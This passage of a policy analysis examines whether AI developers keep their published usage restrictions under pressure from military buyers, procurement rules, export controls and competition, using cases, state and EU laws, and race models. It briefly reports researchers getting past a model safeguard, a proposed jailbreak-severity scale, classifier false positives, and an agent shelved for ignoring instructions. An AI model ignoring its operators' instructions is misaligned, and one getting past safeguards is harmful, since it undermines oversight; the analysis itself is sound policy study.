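The protests probably caused the March amendment. Tillipman attributes it to the backlash and not to a formal legal review, and nothing else that weekend explains why OpenAI would reopen a contract it had just praised. OpenAI was also in a strong position to ask for changes, because the Pentagon had just blacklisted the supplier of the only AI model then running on its classified networks and would have been embarrassed to lose a second developer within a week.

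The amendment covered only surveillance and left the clause on autonomous weapons unchanged. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had worked on OpenAI's robotics team, resigned within days of the amendment. She objected to "surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization", according to Michigan Public (2026). She said OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its guardrails well enough.

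At Google, the staff's protest letter did not change any known term of the deal. More than 560 employees had published the letter hours before news of the deal came out, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He called the contract's limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the military.

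Google had less to fear from its critics than OpenAI did. Its deal drew less public attention, and there are no reports of customers leaving in large numbers. Google could defend the deal by saying it was only matching OpenAI and xAI, which had already accepted similar terms, and by pointing to what had happened to Anthropic.

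## What legal force does a published restriction have?

A restriction on a developer's website has little legal force by itself. California and the European Union now require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but developers may still rewrite them. Contracts can override a published restriction, and in March 2026 the US government drafted a purchasing clause that would have done so for federal agencies. In June the government used export law against two Anthropic models, and the public model became available again only after the company had tightened a safeguard.

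### Laws that hold developers to their frameworks

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. The law concerns catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts, as does a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A framework could therefore satisfy the law while including little about help for human hackers.

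The law leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer, but a developer breaks the law if it ignores a promise that is still in its framework. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew most of its promise to pause and published its reasons the same day.

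The best-known promises may also not be in the document that the state can enforce. Anthropic has a separate framework to meet legal requirements alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, as does OpenAI alongside its Preparedness Framework. California partly addresses this by prohibiting developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, wherever they make them. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

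In February 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent accusation. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI was treating as High for hacking, without the safeguards against the model itself misbehaving that the group said OpenAI's framework required. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, and conceded that its wording was ambiguous. A developer can therefore benefit from writing its own rule vaguely. Only California's attorney general, not a watchdog group, can sue for the penalty.

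In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version dropped the ban. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A note published with Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that on 17 November New York's attorney general announced a unit to lead the act's enforcement.

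The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, a duty that developers can't rewrite. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This resembles the old pause commitments, although each developer proposes its own test of what is acceptable. If a signatory loosened its framework too far, the European Commission could still enforce the act, including by ordering the company to withdraw a model from the market.

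| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
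| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

A $1 million fine would have little effect on a company that can raise $65 billion. The maximum European fine for a developer with $10 billion of revenue would be $300 million, which might affect its release decisions. The state laws also may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

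These laws do little to support restrictions on how customers use a model. California's law deals with catastrophes, and the European act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Neither would have helped Anthropic defend its restriction on mass surveillance.

### The federal purchasing clause

On 6 March 2026, a week after the government blacklisted Anthropic, the General Services Administration (GSA) published the first draft of its clause for AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Under the draft, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's "discretionary policies", and the government could use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". In *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the law firm Burr & Forman called the ban on refusals "clearly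 written in response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic".

The draft would have affected some safeguards much more than others. GSA added that suppliers did not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, so a model trained not to write exploits could arguably have kept refusing. But a supplier can switch off a separate classifier without retraining the main model, and an agency could have demanded that. The supplier could not have relied on its usage policy to refuse, because the clause overrode conflicting terms. A supplier could get different wording for a particular order only if the government agreed.

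Another part of the draft would have made misuse harder to detect. Under its "eyes off" rules, a supplier's staff could look at government data only where strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. A developer might have kept its ban on tracking people without their consent, for example, but had no way to check whether an agency was obeying it.

GSA dropped the ban on refusals and the any-lawful-purpose licence in its second draft, published on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, describe the new draft as a response to industry criticism. The new licence covered only the work defined in a contract and a model's commercially available features. A supplier could presumably sell agencies the same model it sold everyone else, with its ordinary safeguards. Companies had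 also criticised the first draft for its ban on foreign components and its broad scope, so it is hard to tell how much they cared about refusals. Many may only have wanted to avoid maintaining a special version for the government.

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. The table shows the main changes. Its entries for the final clause are based on Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

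| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals based on a supplier's policies | Banned | Ban removed | No ban reported |
| Notice of weaker safeguards | Within 7 days | Within 7 days, with some leeway in emergencies | Within 7 days |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
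| Conflict with the supplier's own terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails |

GSA very probably did not bring back the ban on refusals. Neither Will's account nor Legal 500's contractor guide, *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), mentions such a ban. In FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'*, procurement and civil liberties experts discuss their remaining worries about the clause, but none mentions one.

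One sentence in the final clause might still cause disputes. It requires suppliers to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to respond to prompts "seeking factual information or analysis". The sentence replaced earlier rules against political bias and is probably meant to promote accuracy, but read literally, it creates a duty to answer. An official whose question about a pathogen set off a classifier could argue that the supplier had not made reasonable efforts, and that the clause overrode the supplier's policy. The sentence also mentions training, which the March draft did not. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the wording leaves "a little bit of room" for officials to pressure a supplier, although much less than before.

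The notice requirement, by contrast, makes suppliers tell the government when they weaken a safeguard. A supplier has seven days to report a change that materially "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". Anthropic's September decision to let Fable look for software vulnerabilities might have required notice if the clause had covered it. This is more notice than most customers get, and it addresses the problem that a developer can loosen a classifier without changing its policy. But the notice goes to a contracting officer, so the public may never see it.

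The clause generally excludes AI that contractors use only for their own back-office work, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", an immediate exception to its normal regulations. It plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, so the wording on refusals could change again.

### Eighteen days under export control

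On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order came after the government learned that researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable's safeguards. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everybody because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately.

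Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

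The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

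Both grounds had weaknesses. Mayer Brown explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, as distinct from its weights or source code. The department had also published three opinions, between 2009 and 2014, that using software remotely over the cloud is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked that power. A rule about the intelligence services of a few countries also does not obviously justify excluding a programmer in Canada. However, the models' hacking ability gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services.

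No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued in late June. It said it had lost the tool at the centre of its work "instantaneously" (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No ruling therefore prevents the government from trying the same approach against another developer.

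On 26 June the department exempted trusted partners using Mythos, including their foreign employees, from the order. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. The government did not publish the order, which named one company, whereas the encryption rules of the 1990s applied to a whole industry and lasted for years.

In the meantime Anthropic had worked with the government on a stricter classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and it may have prevented little harm if, as Anthropic said, other models could do the same work. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check its claim.

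Commercial pressure favoured a restriction here. The order took Anthropic's best models away from all its customers at once, while those who disliked false positives could only complain or leave one at a time. Anthropic therefore had more to gain from getting the product back than it had to lose by annoying some programmers. Once the order was gone, it had less commercial reason to keep the restriction. Anthropic had said it would keep working to reduce false positives, and two months later it let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities.

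In one of the government's two disputes with Anthropic, the Pentagon punished the company for refusing to remove limits on the military's own use of Claude. In the other, the Commerce Department acted because a safeguard against outsiders seemed too weak. These positions are compatible if officials want strong models for themselves and tight limits for foreigners, but they give developers little guidance on which restrictions to keep.

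Anthropic has proposed making such interventions more predictable with a common scale for jailbreaks, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the June case would score low on the first measure. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards so that officials could test them before release.

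Other developers may limit a release without being ordered to. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another company released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company called this a short-term step.

### False statements and agreements to slow down

General business law also applies to developers' promises. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives consumers, even unintentionally. In 2020 it alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption for years while keeping keys that could have let Zoom see the contents of video meetings. Zoom settled and had to set up a security programme, but paid no fine. A developer that advertised that it ran a biology classifier on every conversation, then switched it off for some customers, might face a similar complaint.

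A broken promise is harder to challenge legally than a false description. If a company sincerely planned to pause when it said so, and later changed its mind in public, the original statement was probably not deceptive. This seems to be true of Anthropic's withdrawn pause commitment. Anthropic's biology classifiers also did not run on contractors' platforms for eleven months, which is closer to the Zoom case, but only if Anthropic had told customers that the classifiers covered all access to its models.

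Securities law matters more to developers as they sell shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a materially false statement in its registration documents without proving that it meant to mislead them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic filed such documents, which discuss its safety policy. Investors might claim that a company hid the risk of an expensive accident by exaggerating a safeguard. But courts usually dismiss complaints about vague statements, such as "we take safety seriously." A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, as well as by improving its safeguards. Its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording, which is also the hardest for outsiders to check.

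Antitrust law makes joint promises riskier for companies. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development was an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. Successful plaintiffs in such cases can recover three times their losses. These subscribers will have to show that the companies actually agreed, because executives may make similar speeches simply because they hold similar views.

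If developers did agree to slow down, good intentions might not protect them from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that barred members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence because antitrust law assumes that competition serves the public. Developers could more easily defend a shared safety test than a shared limit on their models' capabilities, because the test leaves each company free to release what it likes.

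AI company leaders have continued to discuss cooperating on safety despite the antitrust risk. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on AI capabilities ten weeks after the subscribers sued. A company that restricts its own models independently faces much less antitrust risk than a group that agrees to do so, but its restrictions are hard to keep when rivals don't follow.

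## Which conditions decide whether a restriction survives?

A published restriction costs a developer almost nothing until a customer offers money for the forbidden work or a rival sells a product without the same safeguard. Outsiders may therefore learn little from even a sincere promise about what the developer will do under pressure.

Scholars of international relations study the same problem in threats and promises between states. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes two established ways to make a promise believable to people who know the speaker may be bluffing. The speaker can spend money upfront that can't be recovered, or can make a promise that carries a penalty only if it is broken, which is called tying hands. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies these ideas to AI and adds costs that the speaker pays over time, such as the cost of continually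 verifying how AI systems behave.

Anthropic's original pause commitment could constrain the company only if people would notice a broken promise and penalize Anthropic for it. OpenAI's monitoring of its strongest models uses a lot of computing power, which the company has to keep paying for whether or not anyone is watching. The monitoring is therefore better evidence than a pledge of what a company will give up for safety.

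Developers' announcements often don't help people notice changes to restrictions. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks and checked each change against the developer's account of the revision. For the eight revisions that came with an account, readers could not fully identify 64 percent of the important changes from it, and it gave no hint of 30 percent. Readers were more likely to miss a weakening (70 percent) than a strengthening (52 percent). Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but it had changed its threshold for AI research from acceleration "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" to acceleration from "historical rates".

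Three quarters of the existing commitments that changed became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. But developers also added 173 commitments, so the frameworks may not have become weaker overall. Claude models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. The models disagreed most about whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change, so the 64 percent figure is less certain than the direction of the changes.

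### A chemical industry promise without penalties

American chemical companies made one of the best-studied voluntary promises by an industry. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public began to distrust the whole industry. Its main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution and plant safety. They set their own targets and graded their own progress, an approach one of the association's board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". For at least the first decade, the association expelled nobody for falling short.

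*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme had reduced pollution, using the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants had reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. It weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

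The second result is less secure than the first, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between companies. Few companies joined or left during the period, so this check relied on little data. The safest reading is that Responsible Care did not make its members clean up faster.

King and Lenox suggest that membership acted as a "smoke screen", because outsiders struggled to tell good companies from bad ones and a careless company could point to its membership after an accident. They contrast this with the American nuclear power industry, whose own safety body reportedly did much to reduce the risk of accidents. That body had far fewer members, who competed less, and it had the backing of a government regulator that could shut down a reactor.

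Later research found a similar pattern for pollution but not for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they estimated that membership cut accidents by 69 percent. Another of their methods gave a much smaller reduction, of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year instead of 2.99.

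A likely explanation is that a chemical company loses much of the money when its plant explodes, through wrecked equipment and lost production, while its neighbours breathe most of its pollution. AI developers also bear more of the harm from some dangers than from others. Customers soon stop paying for an agent that ignores their instructions, so OpenAI had a business reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. If someone uses a model to make a virus, most of the harm falls on strangers. Developers' voluntary restraint is therefore probably more reliable for agents that ignore instructions than for models that could help someone make a virus.

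Responsible Care required its members to get third-party certification from 2005, but this did not clearly fix the programme. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no detectable effect on emissions across 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents. One possible reason is that the original codes prescribed procedures rather than pollution levels, so a plant might have passed without polluting less. Outside reviews of safety frameworks could fail in the same way if reviewers check whether a developer held the required meetings but not whether its classifier catches dangerous requests.

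### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI, whereas chemical companies were not racing each other to build a single product. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

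Teams also care who wins. Their enmity, *e*, is 0 if they don't mind losing to a rival and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* equally matched teams and nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety level slightly is more likely to win, and the gain is larger when *μ* is small or *e* is large. But it is also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. These effects balance when:

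safety level = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

In the model, *μ* is the importance of capability relative to safety in winning the race, and *e* is the enmity between teams. When both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance rises to 80 percent. If there are only two teams and their enmity falls to 0.5, both take every precaution.

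Armstrong and colleagues also found that if the two hostile teams know each other's abilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because teams that are nearly level cut more corners. But teams may also learn that they are far apart and therefore compete less, according to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

In these models teams choose their precautions once, but companies can watch each other and respond, which may help them hold back. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two firms that would each prefer to stop developing a dangerous technology if the other stopped too. If stopping is visible at once, a firm can stop first, knowing that its rational rival will see this and follow. If the news travels too slowly, both may continue until disaster. They will certainly continue if each has too little trust that the other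 is rational. At middling levels of trust, faster news can do harm because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances steadily. The firms race when the risk of disaster is low enough and hold back when it is high enough. At risk levels in between, either racing or holding back can sustain itself. Holding back becomes harder if firms can hide their newest systems, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This is a realistic worry, since Anthropic's staff were using Mythos more than three months before the public could.

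*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, because in its model the advantage of arriving first can make players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do better, partly because they see and respond to each other's moves. For AI developers, much therefore depends on whether a company that slows down can expect its competitors to notice and do the same.

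### A model of one developer's decision

Race models leave out the buyer. A simple inequality can include one. A developer keeps a restriction if:

*R* + *L* + *w*(1 − *s*)*H* > *V* + *P*

The left side is the sum of the developer's reasons to keep the restriction, and the right side is the sum of its reasons to drop it. The figures in the table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
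| *R* | Cost of the trust and staff it would lose by dropping the restriction | $90 million |
| *L* | Expected legal penalty for dropping it | $10 million |
| *H* | Harm the buyer could do with the capability | *w* × *H* = $100 million |
| *w* | Weight the developer gives to that harm | Included above |
| *s* | Chance that the buyer gets the same capability elsewhere | 0.2 or 0.9 |
| *V* | Profit from the contract | $60 million |
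| *P* | Expected cost of the buyer's retaliation | $100 million |

If the buyer has only a 20 percent chance of finding another supplier, refusing prevents most of the harm. The left side is 90 + 10 + 80 = 180 and the right side is 160, so the developer keeps the restriction. If the chance is 90 percent, the left side falls to 90 + 10 + 10 = 110 and the developer drops the restriction. With these figures, the decision changes when that chance, *s*, reaches 0.4.

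When one developer drops a limit, *s* rises for all the others, and some of them may then drop theirs. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly argues that under voluntary commitments, when one laboratory weakens its safety standards, others have a market incentive to follow.

Retaliation also matters a great deal. Without it, the right side would be only 60, and the developer would keep the restriction even if every rival offered the same capability. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, *P* was much larger than *V* by the company's own estimates. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that the company expected hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from its Pentagon work alone might be at risk. Anthropic still refused to drop its two limits. It may have cared very much about them,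 or it may have expected the courts to block most of the punishment, as a judge in California soon did.

Ordinary customers usually can't retaliate, but they can gradually weaken a restriction if few people would notice the change. Suppose *R* is 20, *P* is 0 and *s* is 0.9. The left side is then $40 million, less than the $60 million the developer could earn by dropping the restriction, so it drops it. A trusted access programme can change this result. If vetted customers already provide $45 million of that profit, relaxing the restriction on the public product would earn only the other $15 million. That is less than $40 million, so the developer keeps the public restriction.

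People outside a company cannot observe *w*, so they can explain almost any decision afterwards by choosing a convenient value for it. The inequality is therefore more useful for working out whether a change makes a company more or less likely to keep a restriction than for predicting its decision. The inequality also assumes that keeping a restriction never increases harm. If Anthropic is right that a unilateral pause could make the world less safe, the third term would be negative.

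### The cases side by side

The next table compares eleven restrictions. "Power to punish" means a buyer's power to do more to a developer than switch to a competitor, and "pressure to keep it" may come from staff, customers, officials or the public.

| Restriction | Rival suppliers | Power to punish | Revenue at stake | Wording | Outside enforcement | Pressure to keep it | Vetted access | Result |
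| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission papers, 1939 | Paris group | None | None | Clear | None | Weak | Planned | Failed |
| Fission papers, 1940 | Few still publishing | None | None | Case by case | None | Strong | Reviewers only | Kept |
| Encryption exports, 1992–2000 | Many abroad | None | Large | Exact | Government | Strong | Licences | Relaxed |
| DNA screening | Many | None | Small per order | Detailed for members | Little | Weak | Customer checks | Partly kept |
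| Google's weapons ban | Several | Low | Small | Clear | None | Strong, then weaker | None | Removed 2025 |
| Microsoft's surveillance ban | At least one | Low | Tiny | Clear | None | Strong | None | Enforced once |
| Anthropic's pause promise | Several | None | Possibly large | Open to judgment | Notice of changes | Weak | None | Mostly withdrawn |
| Fable's limit on finding flaws | Several | None | Unknown | Clear | Brief export order | Weak | Yes | Dropped |
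| Fable's limit on writing exploits | Unclear | None | Unknown | Clear | Brief export order | Weak | Yes | Kept for the public |
| Anthropic's Pentagon limits | At least two | High | Small | Two named uses | None | Strong | Special terms | Kept |
| OpenAI's Pentagon limits | At least one | High | Unknown | Tied to existing law | None | Strong after signing | Special terms | Partly tightened |

No single column sorts the successes from the failures. Comparing cases that were alike in most respects is more informative.

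Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with the Pentagon in the same week. The Pentagon wanted both companies to permit any lawful use, and could have punished either. Anthropic kept its own wording and lost the business, while OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's standard with conditions. The Pentagon's power to punish therefore can't by itself explain why the companies responded differently.

Anthropic and OpenAI were still in different positions. Anthropic already had two limits in its contract, so everyone would have seen it give them up, whereas OpenAI was writing new terms for classified work. If OpenAI believed its claim that it could enforce its limits itself, it also had less reason to fight over the wording. It said it did not know why Anthropic couldn't reach the same deal. The two cases also aren't independent. By the time OpenAI announced its agreement, the government had blacklisted Anthropic,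 its main rival for this work. This made OpenAI's product more valuable to the Pentagon and showed OpenAI what might happen if it refused.

Staff pressure may have protected Google's weapons ban. Google adopted the ban in 2018 after a large staff protest and removed it in 2025. The next year, a smaller protest failed to stop a classified contract. But three other developers had loosened their military rules in the 13 months before Google did, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed many people's views on weapons. The other developers' decisions may have influenced Google, or the same political and commercial changes may have led all four companies to loosen their rules independently.

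Comparing DNA companies inside and outside a screening consortium gives only limited evidence about whether a shared standard helps restrictions survive. The eight companies that shipped undisguised influenza DNA were all non-members, but nobody gave members the same test. After an earlier test that used disguised sequences, several members said they had recognised the sequences but shipped them anyway. A shared standard may have helped companies spot dangerous DNA without making them much more willing to lose an order.

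An outsider also can't tell from a list of signatories whether the companies were careful before they joined. Careful DNA companies may have joined the consortium because they already screened, whereas polluting chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care.

France is a better comparison for DNA screening because the companies and their competitors were much the same before and after the government publicised its rules. The threat of legal liability therefore probably explains why more of them adopted screening tools.

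### Evidence against each condition

Rival suppliers made it harder to keep a restriction in most of these cases, from the fission papers to Fable's limit on finding software flaws. Yet Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit that could move its data to another cloud company, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon when other developers were willing to sell. People may care whether they take part in a harm even if refusing won't prevent it. The inequality leaves out this motive because it includes only the harm that a refusal prevents.

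The government's power to punish Anthropic did not make it give way, but it may have influenced the companies that negotiated later. Two months after the government blacklisted Anthropic, Google accepted weaker wording than OpenAI did. But xAI had agreed to all lawful use before the blacklisting, so the blacklisting itself can't explain that deal.

Companies usually find it easier to refuse a customer who provides little of their revenue. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue. The figure comes from a prospectus written after agencies had begun to drop Claude, so the share may have been higher before. RSA is a counterexample, because the NSA's reported payment was small for the company but large for one division. A customer's share of total revenue can be misleading if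 the managers who decide are responsible for a single product.

Exact wording makes a breach easier to see, but it doesn't stop a company from openly dropping a restriction. IBM had promised only to stop selling "general purpose" facial recognition, so it could sign a contract for a police face-matching system. Google's list of forbidden applications was clear, but the company deleted it.

Vague limits can also provoke the buyer. According to MeriTalk, the appeals court that ruled against Anthropic cited a dispute over whether the company's contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. The court said the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure how the model would perform. The majority also counted Anthropic's ability to enforce its limits through training as a point against the company. Making a restriction harder to break may therefore give a government buyer more reason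 to punish the developer.

Outside enforcement worked for DNA screening in France, but American physicists withheld their fission papers in 1940 without it. AI developers have sometimes acted without it too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that new models had reached dangerous thresholds. California's law was not yet in force then, and it has not made revisions noticeably clearer since. Zhu found that readers could not fully identify 60 percent of the important changes in three revisions from before 2026 and 67 percent in five later ones, though eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect.

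Staff and customers got OpenAI to reopen its Pentagon contract within days. A protest at Google in 2026 drew about a thousand signatures but did not get the company to do the same. Protest seems to work best when a company fears losing people it can't easily replace, or is already embarrassed. Customers can also press for fewer limits, as most of those who complained about Fable's classifiers did, while the people a restriction protects from a future pandemic don't know to speak up for it.

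A vetting programme can satisfy a customer only if the customer accepts the seller's right to block some work. Vetted access helped Anthropic keep its public limit on writing exploits, because penetration testers could apply for Mythos instead of demanding looser limits on Fable. It did not settle the dispute with the Pentagon, which had passed more checks than any ordinary customer and already had special terms, but objected to letting a supplier set limits at all.

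Fable's two limits on hacking also suggest that the harm a developer expects from a capability, which is not among the seven conditions, may matter more than most of them. Anthropic set both limits for the same customers, and vetted users had a way around each, but it dropped only the limit on finding flaws. Competition from other models may be part of the reason, but writing an exploit is also closer to an attack than finding a flaw is.

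### Too few cases, and not a random sample

Eleven cases are too few to separate the effects of seven conditions. Even if each condition were simply present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations, and the table could cover at most eleven. Four of the cases concern one company, Anthropic, whose leaders may be unusual. Some cases also influenced others, so they aren't independent evidence.

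Secret contracts probably make restrictions look more durable than they are. RSA's deal with the NSA stayed hidden for years. If a developer today privately exempted a large customer from its biology safeguards, a table like this would list the restriction as kept.

A company could also appear to have weakened a restriction when it has not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that a company might simplify its public document while strengthening what its staff do. Quiet refusals, such as Google's withdrawal from the drone swarm contest, are easy to miss. News coverage and court cases probably make clashes between buyers and developers seem more common than they are.

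Developers also choose which restrictions to publish, and they have good reason to prefer those that will cost them little revenue. In 2020, for example, three companies limited their sales of facial recognition to the police, but they had sold little of it to them before. A high survival rate among published restrictions could therefore mainly reflect companies avoiding promises that would lose them a lot of money. To measure the effect of commercial pressure, a researcher would need to know which limits each company considered but didn't publish, and what customers had offered for the work those limits would have ruled out.
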